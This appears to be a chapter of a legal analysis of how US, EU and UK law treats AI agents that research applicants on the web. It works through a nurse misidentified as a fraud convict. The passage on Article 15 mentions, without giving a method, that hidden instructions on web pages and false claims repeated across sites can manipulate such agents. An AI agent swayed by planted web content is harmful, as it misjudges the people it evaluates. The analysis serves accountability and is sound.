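California's new rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they cover fewer deployers (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or make more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A landlord with a few flats would be exempt.

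For the rules to apply, the system must also replace human decision-making, or come close to it. They don't apply if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. If the hospital's recruiter met these conditions but still believed the fraud report, the rules wouldn't cover the hospital.

If the rules apply, they give applicants more than Colorado's act does in some respects. The business must tell Ana beforehand how the system works and what will happen if she opts out. Afterwards she can ask for the system's output, such as her score, and for an explanation of how the system used her information. The business must also let her either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. One exception covers systems that an employer uses solely to assess whether applicants can do the job,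 provided the systems work for this purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. A search for scandals in Ana's past should not qualify, because it doesn't test nursing ability.

California's privacy law doesn't treat information as personal if it is lawfully available from government records or widely distributed media. This could exclude both the nursing register and the newspaper article. But the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that inferences about a person count as personal information even when a business draws them from public sources. Ana may therefore have a right to see the agent's conclusion about her but not the article behind it.

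California's older law, Civil Code section 1786.53, covers employers of any size that look up public records without using an agency. An employer that rejects an applicant because of such a record must give her a copy, even if she has waived her right to one. If the hospital's agent had found the fraud conviction on a court's website, Ana would get a copy and could see that the defendant was someone else. She might get nothing if the agent had only read the newspaper.

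### Illinois and Connecticut

Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions, and has banned uses that discriminate against protected groups. Ana would learn from this notice that an agent was involved, but not what it found or why the hospital rejected her.

Connecticut's CART Act began to impose duties in October 2026. The duty Mills describes requires employers to disclose in certain layoff notices whether AI was involved, so it doesn't help rejected job applicants.

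### Two notices to Ana

Suppose a landlord refuses Ana the flat because of the fraud conviction. In the first case he bought the dossier from a vendor, in a state with no relevant law of its own. An FCRA notice could read:

> We have decided not to rent you Flat 3. We based this decision partly on a report from Example Screening, whose address and phone number are below. Example Screening did not make the decision and cannot tell you the reasons for it. You have 60 days to ask Example Screening for a free copy of your report. You can also dispute any inaccurate or incomplete information in it.

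In the second case the flat is in Colorado and the landlord ran his own agent. A notice that met the standards of the August draft could read:

> We have decided not to rent you Flat 3. We used an automated system that searched the web for your name and gave you a risk score of 0.5 out of 1. We automatically refuse applicants who score above 0.4. The main reason for your score was a 2019 news report that a woman named Ana Silva had been convicted of fraud. The system inferred from your name and city that she was you. The page linked below lists the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. You can also ask for your data, correct factual errors and request that a person reconsider the decision.

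The second notice would let Ana spot the mistake and reply the same day that she has never been convicted of anything. With only the first, she would have to get her report from Example Screening before she knew what to deny.

With the first notice, she can sue Example Screening if it fails to investigate her dispute properly, but with the second she can only complain to the attorney general if the Colorado landlord ignores her.

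Neither notice lets her challenge the landlord's limit of 0.4 unless the limit is discriminatory. She would pass once the conviction was removed. Under a stricter limit, she would also need the landlord to disregard the old charge, and he could answer that prosecutors did charge her. A Colorado reviewer could accept her explanation but wouldn't have to. In both cases, the landlord could already have let the flat to someone else.

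## Duties for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

In the United States, Ana's rights depend largely on who did the research. If she made the same three applications in the European Union, her rights under the EU AI Act would depend mainly on what the agent is for, because the duties that would help her apply only to high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 so that most of these duties begin on 2 December 2027. They also bind American vendors if someone uses the output of their systems in the EU.

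The Act assigns most duties to either the deployer or the *provider*, which develops a system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. A vendor that sells a screening agent is normally the provider. The full definitions are in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked.

### Hiring and lending

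Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people. Point 5(b) covers systems intended for judging people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud.

The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out how the European Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets this list. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. One example, a background-check system that closely resembles the hospital's agent, combines official records with online information and gives recruiters a risk score, a category such as "high risk" or an alert about "controversial online activity". The draft classifies it as high-risk even though a person formally reviews each case, because the review doesn't change what the system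 is for. Under California's rules, by contrast, a capable human reviewer can take a system out of scope.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* lists the four kinds of task that can qualify: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, detecting patterns in past decisions, and preparing for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or behaviour.

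| What the hospital's agent does | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Checks Ana's licence number in the nursing register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed" | No. The draft treats a similar check of lawyers' bar membership as a narrow procedural task |
| Reads the four pages and returns a risk score of 0.5 | Yes. It profiles her |
| Reports, without a score, that she "was convicted of fraud" | Probably |
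| Lists every page that mentions her name, unsorted and without comment | Arguably not |

The third agent has already begun to evaluate Ana when it searches for misconduct, decides that a conviction is hers and puts it in her dossier. A vendor could still argue that it performs only a preparatory task, gathering facts for a recruiter to assess, but the draft also lists alerts among the outputs of its high-risk example. The vendor's argument is stronger for the fourth agent, though a recruiter who sees "fraud" in a list of links may still reject Ana.

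A vendor also cannot avoid the high-risk duties by splitting the agent into one system that searches, another that matches identities and a third that writes. The European Commission would assess linked parts as a whole if they serve a high-risk purpose together, and it mentions agentic systems specifically.

Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus kept the registration requirement but dropped the summary of the provider's reasons. Regulators can still demand the full assessment, but Ana can't.

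If the agent's findings help decide whether Ana gets the car loan, the lender can't convincingly claim that the agent looks into her character and not her ability to repay. As under Colorado's law, the exception for fraud detection shouldn't cover a search for anything unfavourable. According to the draft, point 5(b) doesn't cover loans to companies, even when the lender assesses the owner. If Ana ran a nursing agency as a company and the company borrowed the money, an agent built only for company loans could read the same four pages about her without being high-risk.

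### Private tenants

Annex III doesn't mention private renting. Its entries on essential services cover public benefits and services, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, and emergency calls. The European Commission treats the list as exhaustive. So if a private landlord's AI agent confuses Ana with the convicted woman, the high-risk rules generally don't require the landlord to tell her about the agent, keep logs or explain the refusal. She still has her rights under the GDPR.

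Tenants may have more protection when they apply for subsidised housing. An agent that helps a city allocate subsidised flats is probably high-risk, because point 5(a) covers decisions by public authorities about essential assistance and the Act's preamble mentions housing assistance.

A private landlord's agent might also fall under point 5(b) if it scores whether Ana is likely to pay her rent. Point 5(b) isn't limited to lenders, and the preamble cites access to housing as one reason for regulating credit scores. The landlord could argue that he isn't offering credit. Even if he lost that argument, point 5(b) wouldn't obviously cover an agent that looks only for convictions and gossip.

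The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, and under the draft guidelines a system is high-risk even if only one of its intended purposes is. If a vendor sells the same agent to employers and landlords, the agent is high-risk, and a landlord who uses it arguably has a deployer's duties towards Ana. Her rights would then depend on whether the vendor also sells the agent to employers. Vendors could spare landlords these duties by selling them a separate version.

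The European Commission can add uses to Annex III if they are at least as risky as those already listed, and it must review the list every year. Losing a flat seems at least as serious as being refused a car loan, so there is a good case for adding private renting. The Digital Omnibus left Annex III unchanged.

### When an employer uses a general-purpose assistant

Suppose the hospital has no screening product, and a recruiter asks a general-purpose assistant whether Ana is trustworthy. Who has the provider's duties depends first on how the developer describes the assistant.

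If the developer presented the assistant as useful for almost anything and didn't consistently exclude hiring, the European Commission would count hiring among its intended purposes. The assistant would already be high-risk, with the developer as provider and the hospital as deployer. Terms of use that banned using it for hiring wouldn't change this if the marketing showed recruiters vetting candidates with it.

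On this reading, even a florist who asks the assistant for slogans is using a high-risk system, because some employers will use the same assistant for hiring. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and it has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. A developer could argue that the draft confuses the two, and a court might agree.

Now suppose the developer clearly excludes hiring everywhere it describes the assistant. The assistant isn't high-risk when the hospital buys it. But under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. There are at least two ways to read this:

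- On a broad reading, using the assistant to assess a candidate is enough. One question about Ana could oblige the hospital to write technical documentation, set up a quality-management system and assess whether the assistant complies with the Act.
- On a narrow reading, a recruiter who ignores the terms misuses the assistant without changing its purpose. Nobody then has the high-risk duties, and Ana has no right under the Act to a notice or an explanation.

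A sensible compromise would be to check whether the hospital has adopted the use as its own. It has if it tells staff to run the same written prompt on every applicant, because it has then decided what the assistant is for, but not if one recruiter asks one question against hospital policy. This would still leave casual searches unregulated, and Ana is least likely to discover those. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

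The Digital Omnibus clarified the hospital's position without making it easier. The original developer must normally give a new provider technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. That exclusion could make the hospital a provider, and it would also deprive the hospital of the information it needs to comply.

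If the hospital builds its own agent on top of a language model, it is a provider from the start, because the definition covers organisations that develop systems for their own use. Doing the research in-house takes an employer outside the FCRA in the US but adds to its duties in the EU.

### What the duties would require

| Article | Who must comply | What it would mean for an agent that reads live web pages |
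|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provider | Relevant, representative data for training and testing, with as few errors as possible |
| 12, 19 and 26(6) | Provider and deployer | Automatic logs, which each keeps for at least six months if it controls them |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that state the agent's accuracy and known risks, such as merging namesakes |
| 14 and 26(2) | Provider and deployer | A design that lets a person understand and overrule the agent, and a trained person with the authority to do so |
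| 15 | Provider | Appropriate accuracy, and resistance to errors and manipulation |
| 26(11) | Deployer | Telling Ana that it uses the agent |
| 27 | Lenders, public bodies and private firms that provide public services | An assessment of the effects on people's rights before first use |
| 86 | Deployer | An explanation if Ana asks for one |

The Digital Omnibus amended only two of these articles, 10 and 27, and neither change matters much here. It moved the rules on using sensitive data to detect bias out of Article 10, and it let deployers reuse parts of a GDPR impact assessment in the assessment that Article 27 requires.

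**Data quality.** Article 10 is of limited use to Ana because it covers the data that developers use to train and test a system. The four pages are *input data*, which the Act defines as data "provided to or directly acquired by" the system. Under Article 26, the hospital must make sure that input data is relevant and representative, but only as far as it controls that data. The hospital controls whether the agent receives her date of birth, but not what an anonymous author posts on a forum, so a false accusation could reach her dossier without anyone breaking either rule.

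Ana's best argument under Article 10 is about how the agent was tested. If the provider tested it only on people who are easier to identify than she is, as Chernakov and colleagues did, the provider could hardly claim that its test data represented nurses with common names.

Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't explicitly require them to include copies of web pages. A list of times and web addresses might be enough, even though the pages can change.

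The Act is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the input data that led to a match, and two people must generally confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it. Neither rule applies to an agent that matches a fraud conviction to Ana by her name, though it can do just as much damage to her application.

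The vendor Whitebridge, which says it deletes its reports after 30 days, would have to keep its logs for at least six months if its system is high-risk. The logs wouldn't necessarily include the reports, and the Act gives regulators, not applicants, access to the logs.

Article 15 requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but it doesn't prescribe a measure for screening agents. A vendor could publish a figure like the 98% in the earlier illustration, where most of the agent's flags were wrong. The instructions would be much more useful if they also gave the share of flags that are correct, with a separate figure for people with common names.

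**Manipulation.** Article 15 also requires systems to resist outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities to alter their output. Hidden instructions on a web page are a clear example. The article may not cover someone who posts the same false accusation on three sites, because the agent is then weighing evidence as its designers intended. But trusting a claim because several sites repeat it also looks like a vulnerability, and Chen and colleagues found that agents were far easier to manipulate this way than with hidden instructions.

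**Human oversight.** The recruiter must be able to interpret the dossier, disregard it and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. For that, the dossier would at least have to show which of Ana's details matched the article. Article 14 doesn't require the recruiter to ask Ana about the match.

Before first using its agent, the car lender must complete an impact assessment that identifies who could be harmed and describes the lender's arrangements for oversight and complaints. A public hospital would have to do the same for its hiring agent. A careful assessment would reveal the problem with common names. The lender sends the results to the regulator but doesn't have to show them to borrowers.

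### The right to an explanation

Ana first needs to know that the hospital used an agent. Article 26(11) requires the hospital to tell her but doesn't say when or in how much detail. According to the preamble, the notice should state the system's purpose and mention her right to an explanation. A line in the job advertisement might be enough.

After the rejection, she can use Article 86 to require the hospital to give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

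The hospital could answer in either of these ways:

> An AI system helped us assess your background using public information. The main elements of our decision were your qualifications, your experience and the results of this assessment.

> An AI system searched the web for your name and reported a 2019 fraud conviction. We rejected you mainly because of it.

The first answer arguably follows the wording of Article 86, but it leaves Ana guessing. The preamble supports the second answer, because it says an explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

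Even if Ana gets the second answer, Article 86 doesn't entitle her to the dossier, the news report, its web address or the reading record. It gives her no right to correct the mistake or have someone reconsider her application, and it sets no deadline. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the hospital may direct her to the GDPR.

The hospital could also deny that it based its decision on the agent's output. The article's wording, "on the basis of", could include a decision based on both the agent's output and an interview. The preamble's wording, "based mainly upon", is narrower. Under either wording, only the hospital knows how much weight it gave the conviction.

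If the hospital refuses to explain, Ana can complain to the national regulator. The Act provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover when deployers breach their duties under Article 26, including the duty to notify her. Those fines don't cover breaches of Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, so the penalty for withholding one depends largely on national law. The Act itself gives her no claim for damages.

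### The delay

The duties for hiring and lending systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them by 16 months. The postponement covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties in Articles 10 to 27. The Omnibus didn't mention Article 86, which is in another chapter and has formally applied since August. Ana could therefore argue that Article 86 already entitles her to an explanation. The hospital could reply that no system on the list counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, which is the stronger argument.

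The best argument for the delay is that companies lacked the technical standards they needed. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows official European standards, and without them a vendor has to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means for an agent that searches the web. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By October 2026, only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared. Many countries were also late in appointing regulators, and according to the amending law, keeping the original date would have increased costs significantly.

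The European Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on high-risk AI systems. It published a draft on 19 May, and the delay helped to speed the Digital Omnibus through, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. More than 110 European businesses and other groups had lobbied for a two-year pause. The law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that industry got the guidance it had asked for in the same week that the deadlines moved. The final version is due by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

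These reasons justify delaying some duties more than others. A vendor may need a standard to know how to measure accuracy or resistance to manipulation, but a hospital doesn't need one to tell Ana that it used an agent, or that the agent reported a fraud conviction. Legislators could have kept the original date for notices and explanations and postponed the rest.

The delay also increases the number of agents that may fall outside the rules. The Act won't apply to a high-risk system already on the market on 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly after that date. According to the European Union's amending law, a vendor that has lawfully supplied even one unit of a system by then can keep supplying the same model to new customers under this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but private employers and lenders have no such deadline.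 If Ana applies to a private hospital in 2029 and its agent dates from 2027, she may have no right to a notice or an explanation under the Act.

How long this exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change. Vendors often replace the language model inside their products, and a new model can change which pages an agent relies on and how often it mixes up people with the same name. Regulators would have good reason to call that a significant change. A vendor could reply that the agent still searches, matches and reports in the same way, so its design has not changed.

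## European data-protection and consumer-credit rights

Most of the AI Act's duties don't start until December 2027, but the GDPR has applied since 2018. It covers private landlords as well as hospitals and lenders, and unlike the FCRA it applies whether a vendor or the deployer did the research. Its duties fall mainly on the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use someone's data. The hospital is a controller when it has an agent look Ana up. A vendor may well be one too if it chooses its own queries and matching rules or keeps the results for other customers, but not if it only follows the hospital's instructions.

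### Notice, access and correction

Article 14 applies when a controller gets data about a person from a source other than that person. Within a month, the controller must tell her what kinds of data it has, what it will use them for and where they came from. If it plans to pass the data on, it must tell her by the time it first does so. A vendor that counts as a controller would have to notify Ana by the time it sends the hospital her dossier, which could give her time to prevent a mistaken rejection.

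Notice is not required if it would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The hospital can hardly use this exception, since Ana put her address on the application form. A vendor that received only her name and city has a stronger case for using it. This is perverse, because an agent with so little information is also the most likely to confuse her with someone else.

Article 15 lets Ana ask a controller for a copy of her data and "any available information as to their source". The controller normally has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex.

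| What Ana wants | Is she entitled to it? | What could stop her |
|---|---|---|
| The addresses of the four pages | Yes, if the controller still has them | The agent didn't save them |
| The text that the agent copied | Yes, as far as she needs it to understand and check her data | The controller deleted it, or it contains other people's data |
| The risk score and the agent's conclusions | Yes, because they are personal data even though the agent produced them | A claim of trade secrecy |
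| An explanation of how the agent reached the score | Yes, if the decision was solely automated | A person took a real part in the decision |

The EU Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about the credit agency CRIF that people can get extracts from documents, or even whole documents, if they need them to exercise their rights. Ana needs the sentence in the copied text that gives the convicted woman's age, because it shows that the article is about someone else.

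An article about another woman's conviction becomes Ana's data once the agent attributes the conviction to Ana, because the hospital is then using it to judge her. The hospital could argue more convincingly that a page isn't Ana's data if the agent opened it and correctly rejected it.

If the data are wrong, Ana can rely on Article 5, which requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and to be able to demonstrate that they do. In the US she would have to show that the vendor's procedures were unreasonable. Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. She can use her date of birth to get the conviction removed, and the court's decision to have the dismissal added to the old charge. The anonymous post is as hard to dispute as under the FCRA, because the hospital can reply that its record of the post is accurate.

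Article 18 generally lets Ana stop the hospital from using a disputed item while the hospital checks it. A controller that corrects data must also tell everyone it sent the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. One successful complaint to a vendor could therefore lead it to notify all ten hospitals that bought the same false dossier. But each hospital could correct its file without reopening her application.

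Ana may have a simpler objection to the use of the conviction. Under Article 10, private organisations can use data about criminal convictions and offences only where EU or national law authorises it. If no law lets the hospital check nurses' convictions this way, its agent shouldn't collect the article, whether it is about her or another Ana Silva.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a hospital's software rejects everyone with a risk score above 0.4, Article 22 clearly applies. It is less clear whether Article 22 applies when a vendor supplies the score and somebody else makes the decision.

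The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions.

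The Court held that calculating the score is itself a decision if SCHUFA's customer, here a bank, "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. On SCHUFA's view, nobody could have given OQ a full explanation, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank would not have known how the score was calculated.

Ana's risk score falls under this ruling if the hospital rejects nearly everyone above its cutoff. A dossier that says she was convicted of fraud but gives no score is a harder case, because the ruling concerned a statistical probability and a dossier may contain twenty findings, none of them decisive. But the Court read "decision" broadly, and a hospital that rejects every nurse with a reported fraud conviction relies on that finding as heavily as a bank relies on a score. The dossier should then count as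 a decision, because otherwise vendors could avoid Article 22 by replacing numbers with words. A bare list of links probably shouldn't count, since it doesn't evaluate her.

Proving reliance would be difficult. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about what banks did with the scores, and Ana has no figures on what customers do with dossiers. Whether a dossier counts as a decision could also vary by customer. If one hospital rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with an adverse finding and another rejects 40, the same dossier might be a decision at the first and only advice at the second. The vendor might not know which it will be when its agent writes the dossier.

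If Article 22 does apply, the hospital needs one of the three exceptions. It could hardly argue that a fully automated search for scandal is necessary for an employment contract when a recruiter could compare two dates of birth in a minute. Consent is also doubtful, because an applicant who wants the job isn't really free to refuse. Even under the contract or consent exception, Ana could demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

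### What the explanation must contain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. The data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency claimed trade secrecy, and the little it told her suggested her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the agency had already disclosed enough.

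In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Sending a complex formula or describing every step isn't enough, because most people wouldn't understand either. The explanation must let the person tell which of their data the system used. The Court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

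For Ana, such an explanation could be very short:

> Your average risk was 0.5 and our limit is 0.4. Without the 2019 fraud conviction, your average would have been 0.37.

This is simple arithmetic if software averages the scores. If a language model gives the verdict directly, the vendor would have to remove the article and run the agent again, probably several times. Asking the model for its reasons isn't a reliable alternative to rerunning it, because the explanation has to describe what actually happened.

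The Court also held that a country can't decide in advance to deny people access to their data whenever it would reveal a trade secret, as Austrian law generally did. A company that considers something secret must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person can see. Ana's vendor might be able to withhold its prompts from her as trade secrets, but it would have to show them to the authority or court.

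People have a right to see the underlying data whether or not a decision was solely automated, but they have a right to an explanation only if it was. If a recruiter was involved, Ana might therefore lose the right to an explanation but still be able to see the dossier. Both rights can be slow to enforce. More than five years passed between the Austrian court's decision in CK's favour and the ruling in Luxembourg.

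### The car loan

For the loan, Ana has newer rights under the European Union's Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which has applied since 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000. Article 18 requires lenders to judge creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Lenders can use outside sources, but social networks "shall not be considered as an external source". The preamble, in the text published by the Council of the EU, is broader and excludes any "information obtained from social networks".

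| What the lender's agent reads | Can the lender use it to judge creditworthiness? |
|---|---|
| Ana's Facebook post saying that she has lost her job | No |
| The anonymous forum post accusing her of theft | Almost certainly not, because it isn't about her finances |
| Her own forum post about unpaid debts | Only if the forum isn't a social network |
| A news page quoting her Facebook post about losing her job | Arguably yes under Article 18, but no under the preamble |

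Article 18 doesn't define a social network. A forum where members have profiles and follow each other looks like one, more so than a comment section under a news article.

In the last case, the lender would say its source is the newspaper. The preamble supports the stricter answer, and a looser one would let a lender get around the bar by using any site that copies posts. The answer should be different if the journalist confirmed the job loss with Ana's employer, because the information would no longer come only from the post.

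The fraud conviction doesn't come from a social network, but it isn't clearly a financial circumstance either. The lender could argue that it bears on her "propensity" to repay, a word used in the preamble. The lender would still have to verify the information where appropriate, and any serious check would show that the convicted woman is someone else.

The lender should block social networks before the agent opens them and remove their snippets from the search results, because even a post that the agent rejects can influence its decision.

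The Directive's right to human intervention is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because it applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing. Ana therefore keeps it even if a loan officer reads the dossier and decides. She can ask for a clear explanation, give her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision, though the review doesn't have to end in a loan. The lender must tell her about the refusal without delay, and explain how to contest it if the assessment was automated. The lender must also document and keep the information it used, which neither the hospital nor the landlord has to do under these rules.

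Because a directive doesn't directly bind private lenders, Ana depends on her country's law. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass the necessary laws. In early 2026, Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* listed France and Slovakia as having fully done so. Denmark passed a law that took effect on 20 November 2026, according to Monthio's *CCD2 implementation. What has happened and what it means for lenders*. Malta's regulator was still revising its rulebook at the deadline, according to Chambers' *Malta's transposition of the Consumer Credit Directive II*. Germany had published a draft in June 2025, according to Skadden's *EU and UK Drive Consumer Loan Reforms To Boost Protection* (2025). If Ana's country is late, its courts must still read existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

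### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been able to make such decisions if they provide safeguards, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get human intervention. The stricter limits still apply to decisions that use specially protected data, such as health information.

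Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Many employers seem to misjudge this. The UK's data regulator, the ICO, spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and its *Recruitment rewired* concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to review candidates with low scores, although most of the employers thought that their tools only supported a human decision. In its case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicks the button. A successful candidate can therefore get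 a human decision when a rejected candidate in the same hiring round doesn't.

The employers volunteered, and the ICO doesn't say how many had this problem, so its findings don't show how common it is across the UK. The tools mostly scored written applications, games and interviews, not web research. But a manager with 500 web-research dossiers has the same reason to skip the ones marked "high risk".

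According to the ICO's *Key findings*, these employers didn't think they were making automated decisions, so they hadn't set up the required safeguards. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision. Their privacy notices were often vague, and some only referred candidates to another company's policy.

The ICO's test leaves the same gap as California's rules. If a recruiter with full authority studies Ana's dossier carefully but still believes the fraud report, his involvement is meaningful and the safeguards don't apply. She would have to rely on her rights to access and correction.

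Another difficulty is that the ICO doesn't count yes-or-no filters, such as rejecting people who lack the right to work in the UK, as decisions. The hospital might set up a similar filter for fraud convictions and let its agent fill in the answer. That answer would depend on the agent's judgment about which Ana Silva the article describes, even though the rule itself is fixed. The ICO's reasoning shouldn't extend to this filter, because it covers filters that apply a fixed rule without analysis.

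### Cost, other people's privacy and the proposed changes

Deployers object that answering access requests is expensive. If an agent opened 60 pages about one applicant, someone may have to go through them and remove other people's details. An agent that logs its pages can export them easily, and deployers can reduce the redaction by having the agent read fewer pages. The GDPR also lets controllers refuse or charge for requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". Human review costs more, though UK employers can limit the cost by offering it only to rejected candidates who ask.

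The objection about other people's privacy is more serious. The agent's files may include the convicted woman's address, or the name of a colleague who criticised Ana in confidence. The Court held in CK's case that such conflicts don't justify withholding everything. The hospital can remove the address and let the authority or a court decide whether Ana can see the colleague's name. It has little reason to withhold a newspaper article that anyone can read.

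A vendor that has merged two people's records also risks disclosing one person's data to the other. If the other Ana Silva asked for her file, she might receive the nurse's address and work history. The vendor would have to separate the two women's records before replying, and would discover its mistake in the process.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in the same package that later delayed the AI Act's duties. According to the digital-rights group EDRi (2026), the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. A company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would weaken Ana's best argument against the hospital. Controllers would also get more grounds to refuse access requests or charge for them.

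The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has been more cautious. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text seemed to drop the change to Article 22. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that this position would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, so Ana's rights are unchanged for now.

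Employers and unions disagree about plans to simplify the GDPR. The Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the simplification plan has taken a step in completely the wrong direction. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Turki also notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their employment rights.

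Rejected applicants may request their files as evidence for a discrimination claim, so it could matter a great deal to them whether such requests count as abuse. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data-protection authorities think that abuse should depend on whether a person has bad intentions, not on whether she has a purpose besides data protection. That view fits a 2023 Court of Justice ruling that entitled a patient to a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against his dentist.

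## Whether a person can learn what the agent read

A right to see the pages behind a dossier is useful only if someone saved them. This is easy to do while the agent works, but the pages often can't be reconstructed later. Even a complete log doesn't show which page changed the result.

### Returned, opened, cited and influential pages

Suppose the hospital's agent researches Ana more thoroughly than in the earlier example. It runs four searches, gets ten results from each and opens nine pages. Its dossier cites the same four pages as before: the nursing register, the report of the fraud conviction, the old report of the charge and the anonymous post.

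The agent also opened a people-search profile that mistakenly lists the nurse's address with the other woman's conviction. It relied on this profile to decide that the fraud report was about Ana, but cited only the newspaper.

The software averages the risk ratings of the cited pages, which are 0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 as before, and recommends rejecting anyone above 0.4. Ana scores 0.5. Without the profile, the agent could have linked her to the conviction only by name and city. If it had then left out the news report, her score would have been 0.37, and the agent would have recommended an interview.

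| Set of pages | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Returned by search | 40 | A title, address and snippet for each result |
| Opened | 9 | The pages that the agent fetched |
| Placed before the model | 40 snippets and passages from 9 pages | Whatever text remained after the software cut long pages |
| Cited | 4 | The register, the two news reports and the anonymous post |
| Influential | 2 | The fraud report and the uncited profile |

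An *influential page* is one whose removal would change the agent's output, whether or not the agent cites it. In the table, the output is the recommendation. If the output is the score instead, the register is also influential, because removing it would raise Ana's score to 0.67. Removing the anonymous post would change neither the recommendation nor the score, since the other three ratings also average 0.5. The dossier cites that post but omits a page that decided the recommendation.

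If Ana saw only the citations, she could still disprove the match, but she wouldn't find out about the profile, which could mislead the next employer's agent in the same way.

Removing pages one at a time can miss an influential page. If two people-search sites had made the same mistake, removing either profile would change nothing, because the agent would rely on the other. Removing a page too late can also hide its influence. If the profile prompted the agent to search for the fraud trial, deleting it just before the agent writes its dossier would leave the results of that search in place. A full test would have to rerun the whole search without the profile.

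Pages the agent never opens can matter too. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) compared the choices agents made from identical search results when web addresses and source names were shown and when they were hidden. Showing them raised the preference scores of favoured sources by 5.8 percentage points on average and lowered those of disfavoured sources by 5.9. A record that left out the 31 unopened results would hide this effect.

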